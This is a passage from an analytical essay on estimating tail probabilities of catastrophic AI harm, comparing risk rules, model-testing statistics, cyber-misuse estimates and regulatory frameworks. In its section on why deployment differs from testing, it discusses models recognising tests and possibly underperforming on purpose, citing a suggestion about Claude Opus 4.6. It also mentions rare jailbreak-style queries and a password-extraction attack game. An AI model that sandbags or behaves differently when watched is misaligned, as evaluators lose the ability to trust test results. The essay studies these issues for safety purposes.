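In another paper, Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, tries to derive the heavy tail from how an AI system might fail. Some quantity *a*, called the control parameter, varies at random. It might be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. Below a critical value *a*ᶜ the system is safe. Above it, the system jumps to a new state *x*, and harm increases with *x*. Perrier's theorem assumes that, for large levels of harm *y*,

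$$P(H>y)=P\big(a\ge a_c+\eta(y)\big),\qquad \eta(y)\to0\ \text{ as }\ y\to\infty.$$

If this were true, the chance of extreme harm would nearly equal the chance of crossing the critical value, and a developer could control the risk by monitoring *a*.

The equation cannot hold if harm is always finite. As *y* rises, the left side must fall to zero, but the right side approaches the chance of crossing the critical value, and Perrier assumes this chance is positive.

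The mistake comes from the direction of an inequality. The proof assumes that *x* becomes infinite as *a* falls towards the critical value from above. The worst harm would then occur just past the critical value, so harm exceeds *y* when *a* is within η(*y*) of it, and not when *a* is further away. With this correction the argument does produce a power law. If *x* is (*a* − *a*ᶜ) to the power of −*m*, and harm is *x* to the power of *r*, then

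$$P(H>y)=P\big(0<a-a_c<y^{-1/(mr)}\big)\approx f(a_c)\,y^{-1/(mr)},$$

where *f*(*a*ᶜ) is the probability density of *a* at the critical value. The tail index is 1/(*mr*), even if *a* has a normal distribution. With *m* = ½ and *r* = 2, the index is 1. But the system would have to become less harmful the further it went past the critical value, which is hard to imagine for an attack or a loss of control.

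Perrier's own example works differently. It uses the formula *V* = *x*³ − *ax*, where the system settles at a minimum of *V*. The slope, 3*x*² − *a*, is zero at the minimum, so

$$x=\sqrt{a/3}.$$

At the critical value *a* = 0, *x* is also zero, and it grows gradually as *a* increases, so harm does not diverge at the critical value. If harm is *x*², it equals *a*/3, and the probability that harm exceeds *y* is the probability that *a* exceeds 3*y*. When *a* follows a standard normal distribution, harm exceeds 1 with probability 0.13 per cent and exceeds 2 with probability one in a billion, so the tail is thin.

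In this example, harm has a power-law tail only if *a* already has one. Perrier partly recognises this. He notes that different distributions of *a* lead to different tails, and suggests that computing resources or attacks might grow with few limits. This may be true, but it is an assumption about the control parameter, and he offers no data to support it.

A weaker result survives. If harm above *h* can happen only after the system crosses the critical value, then

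$$P(H>h)\le P(a>a_c).$$

A developer could use this upper bound without knowing anything about the tail, but would need to know what *a* is, where the critical value lies and how often the system might cross it. Perrier does not specify what *a* is.

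## Estimates made for AI systems: model tests and scenario models

A developer who wants to apply Roy's rule needs an exceedance probability for each policy before release. For a system with many users, this probability depends on three quantities. Let *n* be the number of uses, *p* the chance that a single use produces some dangerous behaviour, such as help with a cyberattack, and *s* the chance that one instance of that behaviour causes harm above *h*. If the uses are independent,

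$$P(H>h)\approx 1-e^{-nps}.$$

With a million uses, a *p* of 1 in 10,000 and an *s* of 1 in 100,000, the exceedance probability is about 0.1 per cent. The formula leaves out cases in which many smaller harms add up to more than *h*. Developers can estimate *p* by testing the model, but they have to estimate *s* from scenarios because it depends on attackers, victims and defences outside the laboratory.

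### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer tests a model *m* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power of *m*. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$(1-p)^m=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{m}.$$

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.0003, which would mean about 300 failures in a million uses. To show that a million uses have less than a 1 per cent chance of producing even one failure, the developer would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

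Deployments can be much larger than a million uses. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would miss the problem 99 times out of 100, but a deployment of ten billion prompts would contain about 100 such prompts.

Testers can find rare failures faster by choosing inputs that are likely to cause them. To turn the results into a failure rate, they have to reweight each input by how often it occurs in ordinary use. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous.

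### Forecasting the worst query

A test is more informative if it records how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the dangerous behaviour. A model that refuses a query 9,999 times in 10,000 would pass most tests, but the query's elicitation probability is still 1 in 10,000.

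They convert each elicitation probability *r* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *r*), which rises with *r*. Extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the share of queries above a given score often falls exponentially, so its logarithm follows a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score}>\psi)\approx b-a\psi.$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then estimate that one query in *n* scores above (ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, even when *n* is far larger than the number of queries in the test.

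For example, suppose the worst query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 typically has a probability of one in 10,000. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. Under the straight-line assumption, each further tenfold increase in queries shrinks it by a third of its current value. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an elicitation probability of 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 would have a probability of 1.7 per cent.

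Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For each of four Claude models, the researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores using the mean and standard deviation, much as someone who relies on the safety-first ratio would.

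| | Tail fit | Normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in orders of magnitude | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a set elicitation probability, in orders of magnitude | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one dangerous output, in orders of magnitude (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

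The normal fit did worse on every measure and usually underestimated the risk, as the normal formula did for heavy-tailed harm. The tail fit is still imprecise, with an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

The last row comes closest to what Roy's rule needs. If query *i* has elicitation probability *r*ᵢ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one dangerous output is

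$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i).$$

As with repeated deployments, small chances add up, so this probability can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

Roy's rule requires only a ranking, and one experiment tested the forecasts on ranking. Someone searching for a dangerous query can buy many attempts from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. The forecasts identified the better choice in 63 per cent of 223 settings, compared with 54 per cent for always picking the option that was more often right. When the true probabilities differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time. If ranking deployment policies is about as hard, a developer could usually tell a very dangerous policy from a fairly safe one but would often misrank two similar ones.

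### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail on messages from real users. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and scored each by the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

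They identify two ways this can happen. If the scores have a tail heavier than exponential, the highest ones rise above the straight line. The test may also include no examples of a rare kind of input that appears in deployment, and the other scores may then carry little information about it.

They address this by changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small sample and a much larger one that stands in for deployment. They use the small sample to forecast the highest scores in the large one, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

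They tried this in a game where a small language model must keep a password secret. About 0.3 per cent of the prompts were optimised attacks, so a sample of 44 usually contained none and a sample of 891 usually contained at least one. On new passwords, their method cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and lowered the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training the model only to leak less made it about as safe but cut the forecast error less than sixfold. The advantage was smaller for an agent that had to avoid rare traps on a grid, where the method cut the error 14-fold and ordinary training for higher reward cut it 15-fold. With a simple correction to the forecasts, the reductions were 52-fold for the method and 26-fold for ordinary training.

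Training can also make a model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one trial, Schwarzer and Niekum let training move the scores in either direction and kept the same split of inputs. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Roy's rule, applied to the true probabilities, would favour the original model. The main method therefore blocks adjustments that would directly raise a score.

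The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training requires scores from a deployment-sized set of inputs, so the method would be most useful to a developer who needs many forecasts for similar tasks and can run one large test at the start.

### Why deployment can differ from the test

These forecasts predict behaviour, but behaviour such as using an offensive word or leaking a password may cause no serious harm. Even a perfect forecast of *p* would leave *s* unknown, and the probability of exceeding the threshold is roughly proportional to both *p* and *s* when that probability is small.

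Users also adapt. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, but acknowledge that attackers may change their queries in response to the model. An attacker who finds a query that works can publish it, and thousands of people may then use it. A small beta test may not reveal the problem in advance. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their highest scores.

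Some models may also behave better because they recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises a share *w* of the test inputs and never fails on those. Only the remaining (1 − *w*)*m* trials provide evidence about deployment, so the upper limit on the failure rate becomes

$$p\approx\frac{3}{(1-w)m}.$$

If the model recognises 90 per cent of 10,000 test inputs as tests, the limit rises from 0.0003 to 0.003, and if it recognises all of them, the test provides no limit.

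A model might likewise hide what it can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models improved experts' work on biological protocols. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues suggest that Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was being tested and underperformed. But the samples were small, so the drop could also be noise.

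### An expected-harm model of cyber misuse

Anterola and colleagues want AI companies to adopt common safety thresholds, and they use expected harm to compare ways of releasing a model. For each type of attack *j*, they multiply the number of attempts a year, the chance of success and the average loss per success:

$$E[H_j]=N_j\times P_j\times L_j.$$

These estimates multiply the harm AI adds by a factor for the release conditions. The factor is 1 for a public API and 2 for open weights, because anyone can copy an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

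Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack, choosing the inputs so that the losses add up to the total. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and an average loss of $10,000, which gives $80 billion.

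They then consider a public API for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. For phishing, they assume 20 per cent more attempts and a 12 per cent success rate for the extra attempts, which adds $19.2 billion in harm. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million attempts to 12 per cent, which this estimate leaves out, the total added harm would be $35.2 billion.

Across all ten types, the added harm is $67.9 billion a year, 73 per cent of it from low-skill attacks such as phishing. The calculation leaves out AI's help to defenders, which is probably greatest against these attacks. Even if defenders cancelled all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion a year would remain.

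The chance of success in sophisticated attacks on large companies comes from TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 trials. A separate estimate, based on the chance of success at each step, gives 8.4 per cent instead of 60 per cent. Anterola and colleagues note this sevenfold gap but do not resolve it. The gap has a modest effect on the total, which would still be $49.9 billion if the model never completed the simulated attack.

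Their proposed cyber threshold does not depend on these dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of completing TLO is distinguishable from zero, given a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The test is whether the lower end of an exact confidence interval for that rate is above zero, and one success is always enough to pass it. GPT-5.5, with 2 completions in 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview both cross the threshold.

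Failing to complete TLO in ten trials is weak evidence of safety. By the zero-failure calculation, a model with a 26 per cent chance of completing the attack would fail all ten trials one time in 20. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.6's success rate as below 5 per cent, based on ten trials with no completions. Showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take about 60 trials with no completions.

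### The tail behind an expected-harm figure

The same inputs give a rough probability that a single incident will cost more than $1 billion. Only two of the ten types of attack have an average loss that high: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and compromise of systems on a national scale, at $10 billion. Under a public API, AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of these types a year, which is a 0.26 per cent chance of at least one in a year. These added attacks contribute about $10 million to the $67.9 billion total, so a tenfold rise in their frequency would barely change it.

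| Deployment policy | Expected added harm per year | Chance of an added incident above $1 billion in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | 0.53% |
| Public API | $67.9 billion | 0.26% |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion | 0.12% |
| Gated access | $0.32 billion | 0.02% |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Near zero |

Both columns rank the policies in the same order. Compared with a public API, gated access cuts expected harm more than 200-fold but the chance of a very large incident only 11-fold. Anterola and colleagues assume that identity checks stop nearly all low-skill attackers but are less effective against states, which can pose as legitimate customers. A developer who judged gated access by expected harm would therefore overestimate how well it protects against the worst attacks.

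Limits on expected harm and on exceedance probability can also lead to different decisions. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm of $1 billion a year as a reference point, and only gated access and internal use stay within it. A 1 per cent limit on the chance of a billion-dollar incident would allow every policy, including open weights. They acknowledge that the reference figure comes from laws that define catastrophe by the damage from one incident. If *h* were $1 billion of total harm in a year, the exceedance probability under a public API would be close to 100 per cent, because millions of small thefts would be enough to exceed that total.

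All these probabilities are based on the assumption that every successful attack costs the average for its type. Losses vary, and records of past breaches suggest they vary enormously. Suppose losses from the six types of attack on large organisations and infrastructure follow a Pareto distribution, with the averages unchanged.

| Losses per successful attack | Expected added harm, public API | Chance of an added incident above $1 billion in a year |
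|---|---|---|
| Always equal to the average | $67.9 billion | 0.26% |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | $67.9 billion | 1.6% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | $67.9 billion | 22% |

The exceedance probability rises more than 80-fold between the first row and the last while expected harm stays the same. Most of the 22 per cent comes from ransomware and data theft. Their average loss is $4 million, but there are 4,500 more successful attacks a year. The true figure could be below 22 per cent, because few companies have $1 billion to lose.

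A developer without evidence for one of these distributions should not publish a single tail probability as an estimate. It can publish several, state the assumption behind each, and check whether the ranking of policies changes. The interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion describes uncertainty about the average cost of cybercrime, not variation between attacks, so it doesn't help here. Anterola and colleagues put off simulating that uncertainty and give only point estimates.

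### Why the biological estimate stops short

Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach on biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin for a numerical threshold. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. If each stage's probability assumes success at all the earlier ones, the chance of completing the attack is their product:

$$P=p_1\times p_2\times\cdots\times p_6.$$

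AI raises an attack's overall probability of success most when it helps with the stage least likely to succeed. Raising an early stage's probability from 50 to 100 per cent doubles the overall probability, while raising a later stage's from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies it by ten. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge, which matters most at the early stages. The later stages depend more on materials and practical skill. No test that Anterola and colleagues examined met all three of these criteria: being difficult enough for current models, being widely validated and covering the whole attack.

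A single probability for each stage can also make an attack look harder than it is. If there are two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 19 per cent.

Cyber researchers can check a model against thousands of real attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide a comparable record, and Anterola and colleagues describe any stage probabilities as structured expert judgement. They outline a threshold for when better estimates exist. Analysts would simulate many scenarios and act if, at the 90th percentile, AI multiplied the chance of a successful attack by more than an agreed factor, such as two. This would take uncertainty into account, but a multiplier alone does not give an exceedance probability. That also requires the baseline chance of a successful attack, which nobody knows, and doubling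 a chance of one in a million adds far less risk than doubling a chance of 1 in 100.

### Pricing imagined catastrophes

Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. A US government programme has asked them to estimate the losses from a car bomb that scatters radioactive material over Atlanta, specifying the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost. Keeping the groups apart lets the underwriters give a vivid but implausible scenario a low probability.

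For scenario *k*, let λₖ be the expected number of occurrences a year and ξₖ the average loss per occurrence. The scenario adds λₖξₖ to expected annual harm. An analyst who does no scenario exercise, and notices the scenario only with probability π, omits (1 − π)λₖξₖ on average.

This is again an expected value. To apply Roy's rule, the underwriters would also have to estimate the chance that the loss *Z*ₖ exceeds the threshold. If the scenarios occur independently, the exceedance probability for a single event in one year is

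$$1-\exp\Big(-\sum_k\lambda_k\,P(Z_k>h)\Big).$$

Suppose one scenario happens once a century and costs $500 million on average, while another happens once a millennium and costs $5 billion. Each adds $5 million a year to expected harm. If the first costs more than $1 billion in 2 per cent of cases and the second always does, the first adds 0.02 percentage points to the annual probability of exceeding $1 billion and the second adds 0.1 percentage points.

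Carpenter and colleagues suggest that their framework can handle extreme losses, but their proofs assume that losses have a moment-generating function. This requires the probability of large losses to fall at least exponentially fast, which rules out power-law and lognormal distributions. The exercise could still use heavy-tailed losses, but the results about how much it improves estimates would need new proofs.

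A developer could also manipulate the ranking by spending less time imagining how its preferred policy might fail. Each new scenario raises the estimated exceedance probability or leaves it unchanged, so a policy can look safer because it was examined less thoroughly. Having the same independent team spend the same amount of time on every policy would reduce this problem but not remove it, because the team will still miss some events.

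### Risk factors that fail together

Multiplying probabilities gives the right result only if each one is conditional on the earlier events. Suppose gated access relies on identity checks and monitoring, and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of getting past each. If the two were independent, 1 per cent of attackers would get past both. But if one attacker in ten is skilled and gets past each safeguard 73 per cent of the time, while the rest get past each 3 per cent of the time, the average for each safeguard is still 10 per cent, but 5.4 per cent of attackers get past both.

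A Bayesian network can represent this with a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities affect the probabilities of others. Attacker skill would have arrows to both safeguards. Analysts can also use the network to update probabilities as evidence arrives. If an attacker has got past the monitoring, the chance that the attacker is skilled rises from 10 to 73 per cent, and the chance of getting past the identity checks rises from 10 to 54 per cent.

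*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for setting risk thresholds. A network can combine test results, incident records and expert opinion. One of its nodes could represent whether harm exceeds *h*, and the network would then give the probability that Roy's rule needs.

The experts' influence on the estimate depends on how many trials their opinion counts as. Suppose they put the chance of some failure at 1 per cent and two failures then occur in 50 trials. If their opinion counts as 100 trials, the combined estimate is 2 per cent, and if it counts as 1,000, the estimate is 1.1 per cent. With a limit of 1.5 per cent, a policy would fail under the first weight and pass under the second.

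Jackson and colleagues accept that these networks are hard to validate, because no dataset of intolerable AI harms exists. They suggest several partial checks, including whether a network would have predicted later incidents from earlier data. One such incident is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This check is a reasonable test of the parts of a network that describe how attacks happen, but it would provide little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe.

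Correlation matters even more when many AI agents run on the same model. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt banks' formula for expected credit losses. A single agent's expected harm is the probability of a harmful action times its severity times the agent's "blast radius", or how much the agent can affect. They show that when a fleet of agents shares a model, its expected shortfall can't fall below a certain minimum, however large the fleet becomes.

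Suppose each of 1,000 AI agents has a 1 per cent chance a year of failing and causing a $1 million loss. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If the agents fail independently, losses exceed $21 million less than once in 1,000 years. Now suppose there is a 0.2 per cent chance a year that a shared flaw makes every agent fail, and that each agent otherwise has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of failing. The expected loss is still about $10 million, but the loss at the same 1-in-1,000 level is $1 billion, or 100 times the expected loss.

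Dividing the same $1 billion of exposure among a million agents would remove almost all the independent variation, but the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of years would still be about $206 million, because every agent would fail in a fifth of those years.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, such as limiting how many institutions depend on one model, can lower this minimum. They conclude that detection cannot work at all for irreversible harm, because they assume that a review cannot stop an irreversible action. That assumption would be too pessimistic for a bank that holds large payments until a person approves them.

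Their numerical parameters are also illustrative, and they call estimating real values the main open problem. For Roy's rule, the most important parameter is the probability of a shared flaw, and testing agents one at a time might not reveal it.

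## Regulations and company frameworks: which rule they apply

Regulators in older industries have long set numerical limits on the risk of disasters, including disasters too rare for their frequency to be estimated from past cases. Some limit the probability of exceeding one harm threshold, some limit the probability of exceeding each level of harm, and some limit expected harm. AI laws and company frameworks mostly name a severe harm and call for safeguards once a model has certain capabilities, without stating a tolerable probability.

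| Form of rule | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability limit at one threshold | UK target for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Probability limit at every threshold | Dutch nuclear limit | 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100, and so on |
| Expected-harm limit | US limit for rocket launches | 0.0001 expected casualties per launch |
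| Capability trigger | Most AI company frameworks | No probability |

### Nuclear power and aviation

The UK target comes from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which also sets a more ambitious objective of 1 in 10 million a year. The target works as a chance constraint with a harm threshold of 100 deaths. An operator that meets it still has to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that operators can usually stop adding safeguards only when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

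ALARP is close to the penalty rule that Arzac drew from Markowitz. Suppose a safeguard costs *c* a year and lowers the annual probability of an accident by Δ*p*. If *V* is the value of preventing the accident and *d* is how disproportionate the cost may be, the operator must install the safeguard when

$$c\le d\,V\,\Delta p.$$

If *V* is $1 billion, *d* is 10 and the reduction is one in a million, the operator must spend up to $10,000 a year. The product *dV* corresponds to the penalty λ. British nuclear operators therefore face a fixed limit on the worst risks and, below that limit, a trade-off between spending and risk.

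The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage does not always hurt people, because the containment building may keep the radioactive material inside, but engineers can estimate its probability more easily than the number of deaths. If each of the world's roughly 440 reactors just met the benchmark, one of them would have a core-damage accident about every 23 years.

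The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each type of system failure that would prevent a safe landing to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators derived this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight-hours, and system failures had caused about a tenth of them, or one in 10 million flight-hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

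Nobody can test such a limit directly, since that would take about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and combine the rates. If two control channels each fail about once in 32,000 hours, and fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But if 1 per cent of failures disable both channels together, the probability of losing both is about 300 times the limit. Aviation rules therefore also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

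An AI developer could use the method of dividing a total allowed probability among possible failures. Applying a one-in-a-billion limit would be harder, because the developer has no long record of component failures and its safeguards may share a weakness.

### Limits at every number of deaths

A frequency-number (F-N) line limits how often accidents may kill *N* or more people, for every value of *N*. If *F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of such accidents, a typical limit is

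$$F(N)\le \frac{C}{N^{a}}.$$

The constant *C* sets the overall strictness, and *a* sets how fast the limit falls as accidents get larger. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the limit is a straight line with a slope of −*a*. When *a* is 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. The Dutch nuclear limit that Koessler and colleagues describe has an *a* of 2, so such accidents must be 100 times as rare. They see this as an aversion to large accidents.

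An F-N line can reject a policy that Roy's rule prefers. Policy E, which has a tail index of 1.1, was half as likely as Policy F to cause more than $1 billion of harm but much more likely to cause more than $10 billion. A regulator might, for example, allow a 0.2 per cent chance of exceeding $1 billion and extend this limit to larger harms.

| Harm above | Limit, *a* = 1 | Limit, *a* = 2 | Policy E | Policy F |
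|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.004% | 0.0001% |
| $100 billion | 0.002% | 0.00002% | 0.0003% | 0.0000001% |

If *a* is 2, Policy E breaks the limit for all harms above about $4.7 billion, while Policy F passes at every level of harm. If *a* is 1, both policies pass. An F-N line therefore accounts for severity, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give it.

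The line has the same form as the exceedance curve of a power law, with *a* in place of the tail index. A harm whose tail index is below *a* will break the limit at some number of deaths, unless something caps the deaths first. Suppose an AI system causes accidents with ten or more deaths at a hundredth of the frequency the Dutch limit allows, and the deaths have a tail index of 0.7, as in many of the loss records. The system breaks the limit at about 350 deaths. Making all its accidents another 100 times rarer only raises that number to about 12,000. To comply, the developer would need to make the tail thinner or cap the deaths, for example by keeping the ability to shut the system off.

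Regulators also disagree about how strict the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year. Differences between the activities may explain some of this variation, but a regulator who copied a limit from another industry could justify almost any figure in that range.

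### Evans and Verlander's objection

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander (1997) argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable decisions and conflict with expected utility. A plant fails if its curve rises above the line at any point, even if it is far below the line everywhere else.

For example, a limit might be *F*(*N*) ≤ 0.001/*N*, where *F*(*N*) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people. Plant 1's only possible accident kills exactly 100 people and happens 1.1 times in 100,000 years. The limit at 100 deaths is once in 100,000 years, so Plant 1 fails. Plant 2's accidents kill between 1 and 1,000 people, and its *F*(*N*) equals the limit at every *N* in that range, so it passes. Yet Plant 2 causes 0.0075 expected deaths a year, compared with 0.0011 for Plant 1. Plant 1 is more likely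 than Plant 2 to have an accident that kills at least *N* people only when *N* is between 91 and 100.

A lottery between two plants can also meet the line even if each plant exceeds it. Suppose one plant averages 1.5 accidents with 10 deaths every 10,000 years, and another averages 1.5 accidents with 1,000 deaths every million years. Each frequency is 50% above the line. If a government tosses a coin to decide which plant to build, the frequencies calculated before the toss are about half as high, so the lottery passes. Someone who maximises expected utility and considers both plants unacceptable would also reject the lottery. Telser's rule allowed a similar reversal when a court ruling was pending.

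Evans and Verlander preferred to judge a plant by its expected disutility, which can give large accidents extra weight without setting a fixed limit at each size. This avoids both problems, but it requires assigning a disutility to every number of deaths, and for a heavy-tailed harm the result could depend almost entirely on the largest possible accident. An F-N line at least shows a regulator where a plant's curve exceeds the limit. If the regulator uses the line to decide which plants need a closer look, flagging the wrong one does little damage.

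The FAA's rule for rocket launches limits expected casualties. Koessler and colleagues report that it once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast, and that a combined limit of 1 in 10,000 replaced them in 2016. If two launches both exceed the limit, a coin toss between them also exceeds it, because its expected casualties are the average of theirs. But like any limit on an expected value, the rule gives large accidents no extra weight and cannot handle a harm with an infinite mean.

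### AI laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

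New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar definition of critical harm. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it that December brought its wording closer to California's. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm".

| Source | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
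| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

All three set a harm threshold *h* but no maximum acceptable probability *p*, so they give a developer only one of the two numbers a chance constraint needs. A court could find a risk of 1 in 100 "foreseeable and material", but it is unclear from that phrase whether a risk of 1 in 100,000 would also count. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, which also sets no maximum probability.

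The choice of harm threshold *h* matters too. If losses follow a power law with a tail index of 0.7, a loss above $200 billion is about 41 times rarer than one above $1 billion. With an index of 1.5, it is about 2,800 times rarer. A probability limit that is strict for California's threshold could therefore be very loose for OpenAI's.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million. The law therefore lets companies choose their own rule, and it enforces a probability limit only against companies that have committed to one.

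The European Union comes closer to a probability rule. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers who follow the code estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. But they normally decide whether a risk is acceptable by sorting models into tiers defined by capabilities, and may add risk estimates to the definition. They must also allow a safety margin and may go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. A company could include a chance constraint in its tiers but doesn't need one to comply.

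### Company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists capability thresholds as the first element. The companies differ more in how they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) includes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. This limits the added probability of catastrophic harm but doesn't set a number. The policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions, such as California's, to separate compliance documents.

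Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Weighing benefits against risks is closer to expected value than to Roy's rule, because a large enough benefit can justify a higher risk. Anthropic (2026) describes the reports as quantifying risk, but the policy does not set a probability that would make a model unacceptable.

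The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter in form. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace of development.

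The argument is reasonable, but it makes a limit on total risk hard to enforce. If ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, each can truthfully call its own share small, even though together they add about 1 percentage point. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly because each expects its competitors to do so. As partial protection against this, Anthropic promises to disclose when it considers the absolute risk significant. Its board and an independent trust must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

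Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also starts from capability levels. The company defines its critical levels as those at which a model without safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) added "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" to its assessments, so someone has to decide whether a risk is acceptable and record the decision. The company has not published the probability of harm at which it would refuse deployment.

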